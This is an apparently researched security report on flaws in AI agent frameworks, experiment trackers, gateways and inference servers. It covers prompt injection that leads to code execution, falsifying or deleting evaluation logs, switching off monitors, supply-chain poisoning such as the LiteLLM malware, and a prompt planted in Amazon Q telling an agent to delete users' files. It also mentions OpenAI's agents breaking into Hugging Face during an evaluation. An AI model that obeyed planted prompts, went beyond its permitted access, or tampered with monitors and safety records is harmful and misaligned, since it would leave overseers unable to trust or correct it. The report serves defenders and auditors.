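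PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* says that one document retrieved by the agent could be enough for an attack. CVE-2026-26030 scored 9.8 and affected Semantic Kernel's Python edition before version 1.39.4. CVE-2026-25592 let an attacker write files on the host and affected the .NET edition before version 1.71.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25592* scores it at 9.9, with a high loss of integrity. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41264* describes a flaw of the same type in Flowise. An outsider who could send messages to a certain kind of agent might get the model to write a harmful program, which the server then ran. Version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw.

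These cases have features of both kinds of attack. A model that refuses the malicious instruction protects the server, so safety training has some value here. But if the model fails to refuse even once, the attacker controls the machine and can change the agent without going through the model.

The LangChain flaws disclosed in March 2026 mostly let attackers read data. The Hacker News (2026) describes a path traversal flaw that exposed files (CVE-2026-34070, severity 7.5) and an unsafe deserialization flaw that leaked access keys (CVE-2025-68664, 9.3). The third was an SQL injection flaw in LangGraph, a companion product for multi-step agents (CVE-2025-67644, 7.3). It had the lowest score but is the most relevant to alteration, because it affected the database of checkpoints, where LangGraph saves an agent's progress so that it can resume later. An attacker who could write to that database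 might change an agent's record of its earlier work. That would require the flaw to allow writing as well as reading, and The Hacker News presents all three flaws as ways to extract data.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What they could change | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-34046 | Any account | The logic of another user's agent | 1.5.1 | OSV |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-42863 | Any account | A workflow's workspace, deployment and visibility | 3.1.2 | NVD |
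| Flowise, CVE-2026-69258 | No account | Chat history and other values in a public workflow | 3.1.3 | INCIBE |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Network access | Any workflow on the server (inferred) | After 1.10.0 | Field Effect |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-40933 | An account, or a user who imports a file | Any workflow on the server (inferred) | 3.1.0 | Infosecurity Magazine, Vulners |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | Text that the agent reads | The agent's program and its tools (inferred) | Python 1.39.4 | PointGuard AI |

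## Could logs, evaluation results and monitors be falsified or switched off?

An operator who suspects that someone has altered a model or its answers will read the logs, test the model again and check what the monitors flagged. This evidence passes through the same kind of networked software as the rest of the system. Observability tools, for example, record what an AI application does so that developers can test and debug it. Disclosed flaws in these tools and in experiment trackers have allowed people to add, change or delete records. Nobody is publicly known to have used one of these flaws to falsify evidence about a system's safety.

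### What developers use the records for

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release and how closely to guard it. OpenAI tests its models before release partly to work out which safeguards they will need, so a falsely low score on a hacking test could leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Results can also delay development. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this was one of two reasons it slowed down, including by pausing some training for two weeks. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Someone who could edit such results could influence a very expensive decision without changing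 the model.

Outside assessors also depend on company records. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR ran its own tests on the companies' models but relied partly on the companies for information about how they used and monitored AI, so any false records behind that information could have misled it.

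Investigators use logs to reconstruct what happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, The Record reports. OpenAI's own records showed that a monitoring tool had flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced the alert to a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Accurate records don't guarantee good decisions, but these did let OpenAI see later what it had missed.

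Monitors need an accurate record of what the AI system is doing. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives the whole conversation, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In July OpenAI described a monitor that follows an agent's entire session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging about the monitor's judgement, but it doesn't show what would happen if somebody tampered with the monitor's input.

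### Changed records, missing records and false input

A correct record can be changed or deleted before anyone reads it. At the bank, a failed test might become a pass, or a conversation in which the assistant gave out a wrong account number might disappear. False entries can do similar harm, because many safety figures are averages over a large number of records. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits, protects against changes and deletions but not against false additions.

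Other records may never be created, because an administrator turned off logging for one team or the server crashed before saving an entry. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's internal monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic in March 2026, mainly in custom or local setups. That traffic isn't a random sample of the company's work, so its share of the total is a poor guide to its share of the risk. Missing records are also hard to notice. The bank might discover one only by comparing its logs with a separate count, such as the model provider's bill.

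A monitor can also work correctly but receive false input. In Obsidian's attack on Claude Code, a forged action passed an automatic check that relied on information from the compromised gateway. The log of such a check may accurately record a decision about something that never happened. This is probably the hardest of these failures to find afterwards, because neither the monitor nor its log is faulty.

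### MLflow

MLflow has more disclosed flaws of this kind than the other products discussed here, though this may be partly because researchers have looked harder at it. Several of the reports came through huntr, a site that pays researchers to find flaws in AI software.

The most direct example is OSV's *CVE-2026-8147* (2026), which reports that any logged-in user could read, change or delete MLflow's step-by-step traces, even in experiments they had no permission to open. It also lists the destruction of audit logs among the consequences. If the bank's teams shared one server, an employee with no connection to the assistant could have deleted the evidence of its mistakes.

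OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) describes a flaw that let people without an account add false traces to an experiment and cancel running jobs, even when the server's operator had turned on logins. OSV doesn't list changes to existing traces among the effects, so records of genuine failures would still have been in the database, though perhaps among many false entries. Cancelling an evaluation could also prevent a record from being written.

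Two other flaws let people who did have an account add false information. NVD's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) describes how users with no permissions on an experiment could create assessments, which are judgements attached to a trace, such as whether an answer was acceptable. NVD gives no fixed version. The later fix for changing and deleting traces may also cover assessments, but OSV doesn't mention them, so operators who rely on assessments may want to check. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69146* describes a way to add false information about the datasets behind a run. This could matter as much as a false score, for example if a score of 95% came from an easier test than the one on record.

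OSV's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) describes another flaw, through which a malicious website could use an employee's browser to query, change and delete experiments on an MLflow server. Keeping the server off the public internet would not have prevented this if the employee's computer could reach it.

CVE-2026-2651, the file-overwriting flaw from the discussion of model swaps, could also affect evaluation reports, since teams can store them as files on the same server. By contrast, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026) describes a flaw that only let users download model files they had no right to see. OSV's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) covers an SSRF flaw that mainly put secrets at risk, rated high for loss of confidentiality and low for loss of integrity. It is separate from the SSRF flaw that attackers exploited in August.

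### ClearML and the checksum that stayed the same

ClearML, another platform for tracking experiments and storing models, is the clearest example of how stored files could change without users noticing. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) reported six flaws in it. The most relevant was that the file server, which by default held models and other files produced by experiments, did not require authentication. Anyone who could reach the server could read, replace or delete those files.

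ClearML's web page continued to show the original file size and checksum after such a change. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents and used to detect changes. A user who relied on the page could wrongly have concluded that the file was unchanged. Someone who downloaded the file and recalculated the checksum would have found the difference.

HiddenLayer also searched the internet for ClearML servers and got 179 results. Of the servers it could reach, 19% had no login on their web page, and some others let strangers register an account. ClearML's documentation had warned operators that a secure installation needed extra steps. HiddenLayer says the developers worked with it to resolve the flaws well within 90 days. HiddenLayer demonstrated that an attacker could change stored files in the versions of that time, but it is an inference that an attacker could use this to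 falsify a safety evaluation.

### LangSmith, Langfuse and Weave

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring AI applications, processes nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security. In December 2025 Miggo reported a flaw in LangSmith that let an attacker take over the account of a logged-in user who visited a malicious website. The attacker could then read traces and system prompts, change settings and delete projects. The stolen access expired after five minutes, which limits how much an attacker could read but leaves enough time to delete a project. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

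Noma Security found an earlier flaw, which it named AgentSmith, in LangSmith's public library of prompts and agents. The Hacker News (2025) explains that someone could publish an agent whose settings sent all its traffic through a server they controlled. Anyone who tried the agent would expose their prompts, documents and access keys, and a company that copied it into its own systems would keep leaking data. LangChain fixed the flaw in November 2024, eight days after Noma reported it, and added a warning for users who copy an agent with such settings. According to BeyondMachines, LangChain said the problem was limited to public sharing and did not affect the wider platform.

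AgentSmith, a flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub, could have corrupted test results, although most coverage treated it as a data leak. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* notes that an attacker could manipulate the model's responses. Security Magazine's *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (2025) reports that Noma showed the attacker's server could impersonate a model. A developer evaluating an affected agent might therefore have accurately recorded answers that the intended model never gave. The effect on evaluations is an inference, and Security Magazine reports no evidence of active exploitation.

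A third LangSmith flaw was in the software that applications use to send it traces. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) describes how an attacker could have traces sent to their own server. GitLab presents this only as a leak. The advisory doesn't establish whether the traces would still reach LangSmith. If they didn't, the operator's records would also have a gap.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59305* (2025) describes a flaw in Langfuse, an open-source tool, that let any logged-in user start or repeat the process that moves stored data into a new structure, which might corrupt the data or stop the service. An attacker could destroy evidence this way, but would have little control over the result and could not use the flaw to turn a failed evaluation into a pass. Another Langfuse flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026), exposed only stored keys for model providers to ordinary members of a project.

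Weave, from Weights & Biases, records and evaluates AI applications. GCVE's *CVE-2024-7340* (2024) describes a path traversal flaw that leaked files from Weave's server. The server's administrator can normally do much more than read files, and GCVE adds that in various common situations a low-privileged user could go on to assume that role.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Reading or writing | Fixed in | Source |
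|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, CVE-2026-8147 | Any account | Writing: change or delete traces | 3.14.0 | OSV |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2652 | No account | Writing: add traces, cancel jobs | 3.10.0 | OSV |
| MLflow, CVE-2025-15381 | Any account | Writing: add assessments | Not given | NVD |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-69146 | Any account | Writing: add dataset information | 3.15.0 | SentinelOne |
| MLflow, CVE-2025-14279 | A user who visits a malicious website | Writing: change or delete experiments | 3.5.0 | OSV |
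| MLflow, CVE-2026-2393 | Any account | Mainly reading | 3.9.0 | OSV |
| MLflow, PYSEC-2026-94 | Any account | Reading only | After 3.10.1 | OSV |
| ClearML, CVE-2024-24592 | Network access | Writing: replace or delete files | Not given | HiddenLayer |
| LangSmith, CVE-2026-25750 | A logged-in user who visits a malicious website | Writing: change settings, delete projects | 0.12.71 (self-hosted) | Miggo Security |
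| LangSmith, AgentSmith | A user who tries a malicious shared agent | Mainly reading, but could replace answers | November 2024 (cloud service) | The Hacker News, Hackread |
| LangSmith client software, CVE-2026-25528 | Ability to send requests to the application | Reading only | Not given | GitLab |
| Langfuse, CVE-2025-59305 | Any account | Writing: corruption, not chosen edits | 3.109.0 | INCIBE |
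| Langfuse, CVE-2026-41487 | Membership of a project | Reading only | 3.167.0 | OSV |
| Weave, CVE-2024-7340 | A low-privilege account | Reading that could lead to administrator access | After 0.50.7 | GCVE |

### Has anyone falsified safety evidence?

There is no publicly known case of an intruder using a software flaw to falsify an evaluation result, a safety log or a monitor's output. Attackers did exploit MLflow in 2026, but nothing public shows that they changed the evidence for a model's safety.

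Companies rarely publish their internal test records, so outsiders are unlikely to spot a false one, and the operator might have to rely on the same records that the intruder changed. However, few outsiders would gain from making a model look safer than it is. People who want a release to go ahead have the clearest motive, and some of them can probably edit the results without exploiting a flaw.

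### Switching off a monitor

A monitor's settings are usually stored in a database or configuration file, so an attacker who exploits a flaw to gain write access to them can disable the monitor without interfering with the model. The three LiteLLM flaws that Obsidian combined would have given an ordinary user an administrator's control over filters and logging. Administrators can already disable safety filters, so it is reasonable to infer that an attacker could use these flaws to do the same.

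If an intruder switched off an operator's monitor, the operator would be in the same position as OpenAI in July, when the monitor that would have warned it about the Hugging Face intrusion wasn't running.

### Two safeguards with one weakness

Operators often use several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose the bank has a filter in its gateway and a second monitor that reads the gateway's logs, and that each misses 10% of bad actions. If they fail independently, the share that both miss is:

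10% × 10% = 1%

But both depend on the gateway. Now suppose that a single compromise of the gateway disables both of them 2% of the time. During the other 98% they work as before, so the share of bad actions that gets past both is:

2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98%

The result is almost three times the original estimate, and the shared weakness accounts for about two thirds of it (2 ÷ 2.98). The same calculation shows how much various improvements would help.

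| Change | Calculation | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% + 98% × 1% | 2.98% |
| One monitor improves and misses only 5% | 2% + 98% × 0.5% | 2.49% |
| The bank adds a third monitor that also depends on the gateway | 2% + 98% × 0.1% | 2.10% |
| The bank halves the time that a compromise disables both | 1% + 99% × 1% | 1.99% |

Adding more monitors behind the same gateway can't bring the figure below 2%. These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them favor the bank. Monitors built on similar models may overlook the same things, and together they would then miss more than 1% even without an attacker. The calculation also assumes that bad actions are no more common while the safeguards are off, but an intruder who disables the safeguards probably has a bad action planned.

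OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another". For the bank, this would mean giving the second monitor its own copy of each conversation from a source other than the gateway, and preventing gateway administrators from changing the monitor's settings.

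## Can a poisoned or copied software component do the same?

Suppose the bank fixes every disclosed flaw in its gateway and keeps the server off the public internet. An attacker could still get code onto the server, because the bank didn't write most of the software it runs. Like most modern software, the gateway relies on packages, which are ready-made components that developers download from public registries. If someone plants malicious code in one, the bank may install it without knowing.

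A package runs with the same rights as the program that loads it. A poisoned package in a gateway can therefore usually access the provider keys and every prompt and answer that passes through, much as an attacker could after exploiting a remote code execution flaw. The bank's own installation process brings the package in, and the package can then send data out, so the attacker doesn't have to reach the server as they would to exploit a web flaw.

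Installing updates quickly is among the best protections against web flaws, but it can make this problem worse, because an operator who always installs the newest version will be among the first to install a poisoned one. The bank may not have chosen the poisoned package itself, since packages often bring in others they depend on.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware there comes in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Careful developers can avoid many of those, but in this case the attackers changed a package that people already used and trusted.

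Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated process that builds and publishes their software.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three reasons why this exposed their product. The process fetched Trivy without fixing the version. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lasting passwords for publishing new releases, so the attackers could upload their own versions directly to PyPI.

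LiteLLM's source code never contained the malicious code, according to Dholakia and Jaff. The malicious code was only in the packages on PyPI, so reviewing the public source code would not have revealed it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, treats this mismatch between source code and distributed packages as the main lesson of the incident.

### What the malicious versions did

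The two versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and secrets stored in the settings of running programs. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

Both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server program. The second also had a file that ran automatically when Python started, so that file could affect a computer where nobody had started the gateway. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found that it also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that companies use to run their services.

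FutureSearch also reports that LiteLLM's owner account closed the public discussion warning users about the malware, and that hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the account, which would mean they interfered with the warning as well as the software.

### How long the versions were available

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine is more convincing, because its timeline puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have passed.

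The download figures also favour the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, the expected number of installations of all versions is:

40 minutes × 1,700 = 68,000

152 minutes × 1,700 = 258,400

Forty minutes would be too short for 119,000 malicious installations, even if every installation in that time had fetched a malicious version. Over 152 minutes, the malicious share is 119,000 ÷ 258,400, or about 46%, which is in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version available.

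The 119,000 downloads don't represent as many victims, because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day and one organisation can have hundreds of these systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that attackers had taken secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, including many large technology companies.

### Who escaped and how LiteLLM responded

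Whether an operator was affected depended largely on how they had installed LiteLLM. Those who used LiteLLM's cloud service, the official ready-to-run image, or an installation from the source code were safe. The image was safe because it specifies exact versions of the packages it uses. People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without choosing a version, or if other software did so for them. LiteLLM lists agent frameworks as an example of such software, so a developer who had never heard of LiteLLM could have been affected.

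The maintainers and PyPI removed both versions by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's security subsidiary Mandiant to investigate. It compared its earlier releases with the source code and found no sign of tampering in versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. On 30 March it released 1.83.0 through a rebuilt publishing process that separates the steps. This version is clean, but operators should run a much newer one because of the other flaws in LiteLLM's own code described earlier.

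By then the attackers had moved on to Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog reports that two malicious versions of it appeared on PyPI on 27 March. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which malware steals developers' publishing keys and the attackers use those keys to poison more packages.

### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the campaign. Vicens (2026) reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Reuters) that the men face 14 charges between them and that US prosecutors announced an indictment against the younger man.

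Police estimate that the group's malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and that it enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials and 300 gigabytes of data. The police estimate covers the whole campaign, yet is lower than CloudSEK's count for LiteLLM alone. The police figure is probably a minimum, since officers had only begun to examine the seized data and expected to find more victims.

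The charges are unproven. KrebsOnSecurity interviewed the man it identifies as TeamPCP's leader and reports that he was one of the two arrested. He said he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and that somebody else had taken over.

Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* lists "unauthorized modification of data" among the charges against the younger man. The public accounts do not connect this charge to a model, prompt or monitor. In the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an Australian officer said the group could have sold its access, copied data, or locked or disrupted a victim's systems, but he did not mention changing how an AI system behaves.

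### Was anything altered?

The attackers changed the gateway software, but the known harm is theft. It is reasonable to infer that they could also have altered AI systems, for example by rewriting answers on an affected gateway, as Obsidian did in its demonstration. That would have required more code but not another break-in.

The stolen credentials may also keep working after the bank removes the malicious package. A thief with a cloud key that can write to the bank's model storage could replace the model months later, unless the bank had cancelled the key.

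The group's apparent motives make such an attack less likely but don't rule it out. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security who has followed TeamPCP, told KrebsOnSecurity that its members seem to be motivated by a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology. Someone who wants attention might enjoy making a well-known chatbot say something absurd, even if it earned them no money.

### PyTorch and Ultralytics

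Attackers had already poisoned AI software in similar ways. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch kept the real component on its own server, but the installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. For five days, people who installed the Linux version of PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental release updated daily, could receive the fake. It stole system information and files, including login keys. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected, and there is no sign that the attacker altered a model.

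The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software, more closely resembles the LiteLLM case. According to PyPI's analysis, the attackers first compromised the project's automated publishing process and later used a publishing key. The malicious versions mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, but the attackers are not known to have changed any models or stolen any data.

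The PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attackers could run their own code on machines that people used for AI work. As far as anyone knows, they used that access to steal data or mine cryptocurrency, as they might have on any other computer. This fits the earlier argument that criminals seldom bother with alteration, though theft and mining are also easier to notice than alteration.

### The instructions planted in Amazon Q

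In July 2025, an outside attacker targeted the AI system itself, in this case Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can install as an extension to their code editor. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to change the extension's public source code, and AWS shipped the change in version 1.84.0.

The planted content was a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and Amazon cloud resources. The attacker didn't need to write a program to find and delete them, because the agent already had the tools to do it.

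AWS said that the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, and that it changed no services or customer environments. AWS withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0. The attacker therefore altered an AI product's instructions through its software supply chain, but is not known to have changed the product's behaviour. This was partly luck, since a more careful attacker would have tested the code first.

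The instruction was also unusually crude. A user would notice missing files, and a well-trained model might refuse to delete everything. As with system prompts, a subtler instruction, such as one to skip a certain security check, would be harder to catch. A scanner that looks for malicious programs could miss either kind of instruction, because the harmful part is ordinary English.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

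A flaw can also spread without an attacker, when developers copy code that already contains it. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a shared package once, and every product that uses the package can then upgrade. When products contain copies of the code instead, each team has to find and fix the flaw itself. A tool that checks package names and versions may not help, because the copied file no longer has the original name.

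Oligo, a security company, found this pattern in several inference servers and called it ShadowMQ. The servers used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and accepted messages without checking who had sent them. They unpacked the messages with pickle, the unsafe Python format, so anyone who could reach a server's ZeroMQ connection could run their own code on it.

Some developers had copied entire files with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models, which has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. The table shows how unevenly the fixes had arrived by November 2025, when Oligo published its findings.

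| Software | Flaw | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama framework | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Still in an older part of the program, which vLLM no longer used by default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed |
| SGLang | No identifier given | Incompletely fixed |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No identifier given | Not fixed |

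Researchers found these flaws, and Oligo's work doesn't show that anyone used them to alter a model. That possibility is inferred from the control an attacker would gain over the server. But ShadowMQ does weaken the common defence of using several different products so that a single flaw can't affect them all. A bank that ran vLLM and kept SGLang as a backup could have had the same mistake in both.

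CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a later case with the same combination of an open ZeroMQ connection and pickle. It says the case resembles two other flaws from 2026.

### LMCache

LMCache had a very similar flaw. This open-source program speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing their intermediate results. The flaw was in the feature that lets several servers share one cache. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an attacker could run code on the cache server by sending it one network message, without logging in.

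The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026 and scored it 9.8. The flaw first appeared in version 0.3.9 of LMCache, released in October 2025, and stayed there for almost a year after Oligo publicised the same mistake in other software. The public accounts don't show whether LMCache's developers copied the code or made the mistake independently.

By default, the cache server accepts connections only from its own machine, so a typical single-machine installation was safe from outsiders. But LMCache's example for larger deployments opened the server to the whole network, and operators often copy such examples. The official images also ran the program with full administrator rights.

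No fix existed when JFrog disclosed the flaw, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, lists 0.5.6 as the fixed version. That version replaces pickle with a safer format, and its examples no longer open the server to the network.

Upgrading may not fix every flaw. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more disclosed on the same day in versions up to 0.5.5, and marks none of them as fixed. The most severe, CVE-2026-107204, scores 9.3 and also allows remote code execution without a login. Test versions of 0.5.6 closed one administrative service to outside connections, so the upgrade probably reduces the risk from at least some of these flaws.

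There are no public reports of attackers using CVE-2026-105192 to steal or alter anything. An intruder who controlled the cache could presumably change the stored results that the inference server uses to produce its answers, while leaving the weights, system prompt and gateway unchanged. This is an inference, and steering an answer in a chosen direction this way would take considerable skill.

An older and much less severe LMCache flaw affects answers more directly. CVE-2026-10813, disclosed in June and since fixed, scores only 1.1. LMCache labelled images and similar content with one of just 65,536 possible identifiers, so two different images could receive the same one. The server might then use stored results from the wrong image. If the cache holds *k* different images with randomly distributed identifiers, the chance that at least two share one is approximately:

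P ≈ 1 − e^(−k² ÷ (2 × 65,536))

For 300 images this is about 50%. A shared identifier wouldn't always cause a wrong answer, since the surrounding text would presumably have to match too. An attacker could create a match on purpose, but would already need some access to the machine, which helps explain the low score. A researcher has published a demonstration of the flaw.

### How common are vulnerable components?

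*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, published in August 2025, examined the third-party packages used by 52 open-source language models. It found that 75.8% of models had at least one vulnerable package listed in their configuration files. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of models out of 52, so it presumably covers only those with such files.

The study also found that half of the vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56.2 months (about 4.7 years) before they were disclosed, significantly longer than in Python software in general. Operators can't find a flaw by checking packages against public lists until it has been disclosed.

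A vulnerable package doesn't necessarily make a model's server vulnerable. The faulty function may never run, or outsiders may be unable to reach it, and an operator can often install a newer version than the one the model's developers listed. The 75.8% therefore measures how often developers publish models with outdated or flawed components, and the share of deployed systems that an attacker could alter is probably much lower.

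## What have attackers done with these flaws so far?

Attackers have exploited ordinary flaws in AI gateways, experiment trackers, agent frameworks and document-search software, mostly to steal credentials or to use other people's processors for free. In one documented case, the intruder also rewrote part of an AI application to steal more credentials. There is no public report of an intruder using such a flaw to change what a model tells its users.

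### How many AI servers can strangers reach?

An attacker may not need a software bug if a program has no login and its owner has put it on the public internet. Most counts of such servers are of Ollama, a program for running open models, because it is popular and has no built-in login. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

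People usually worry that strangers will use or copy the models on open Ollama servers. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack notes that strangers can also delete models, install others, and create models with their own system prompts. It tested deletion on its own installation, which required no credentials. A model that a stranger adds does nothing until an application requests it, but deleting a model would stop any application that relied on it.

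Estimates of how many servers are open vary widely. The largest comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, which found 175,108 different hosts running Ollama over 293 days. But 36% of them appeared only once, and some of those may have been machines already counted under another address. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

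Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. Censys excluded those running more than 45 different services because they were probably honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers). That left 10,600, of which only about 1,500 answered either of two test prompts. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers were not on the program's usual port (the numbered channel for its connections), so a scanner that checks only that port would miss them.

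LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that 12,269 servers required no login in February 2026. About 1,000 of them ran versions with the path traversal flaw that Ollama had fixed in 2024.

It is harder to say how fast the number is growing. In April 2026 insecurestack found more than 25,000 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cisco had found 1,139 with the same search in September 2025. The real increase was probably much smaller than these counts suggest, because Censys counted at least 10,600 hosts that September, so Shodan must have been missing most of them. insecurestack, however, doubts that better indexing by Shodan could explain a 22-fold rise. longform.social compared Shodan with Censys and estimated 25,000 to 30,000 servers on 11 May.

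Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, looked only at hosts whose names suggested that they ran AI software. Of about 5,200 Ollama servers, 1,652 answered a one-word greeting. Much smaller shares of other products were open, with 92 of 2,650 Flowise servers, 25 of 300 Langflow servers and 24 of 12,000 installations of Open WebUI, a chat interface. The open Flowise servers may pose a greater risk of alteration than the far more numerous Ollama servers, because they expose whole agents. Marr notes that an outsider could have changed their workflows or poisoned their responses, and that their owners included organisations in government and finance.

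Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an authentication gate. This figure is the most recent and covers more than Ollama.

| Source | When | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | Ollama hosts, without likely honeypots | 10,600 |
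| Censys | The same month | Ollama hosts that answered a test prompt | 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers on Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Ollama servers on Shodan and Censys | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Marr | 2026 | Ollama servers that answered a greeting, out of 5,200 | 1,652 |
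| Paganini | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |

Many of these servers are probably hobby projects that nobody else depends on. When insecurestack checked 254 hosts in the EU, only 8% to 12% had a model loaded in memory at any one time. Scans also don't show who relies on a server, and a student's experiment can look the same as a company's customer service bot, so none of the totals is an estimate of how many important AI systems an outsider could alter.

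### How quickly do attacks follow disclosure?

Even software with protection is at risk once somebody publishes a flaw in it. In the best-documented case, LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had an SSRF flaw in the function that fetches images for a model. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone attacked the company's LMDeploy honeypot 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main list of advisories. No public attack code existed at the time, but Sysdig thinks the advisory had enough detail for an attacker to write some.

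The 12-hour figure depends on the starting point. Sysdig counted from when the details appeared on the main list, because advisories on a project's own page are hard to search, but the details were already public in less prominent places.

| Starting point | Published (UTC) | Time until the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's own page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry in the US National Vulnerability Database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
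| Advisory on GitHub's main list | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig set up the honeypot only after the advisory reached the main list, so the honeypot could not have recorded an earlier attack. Someone may have attacked a real LMDeploy server before then.

The attacker spent eight minutes on the decoy, looking for cloud credentials, checking which other services were running behind the server, and trying an administrative function that disconnects one part of a large LMDeploy installation from another. The last of these could have disrupted a real service, but it would not have changed the model's answers. LMDeploy 0.12.3 fixes the flaw. LMDeploy is much less popular than vLLM or Ollama, so the attack suggests that using obscure software offers little protection.

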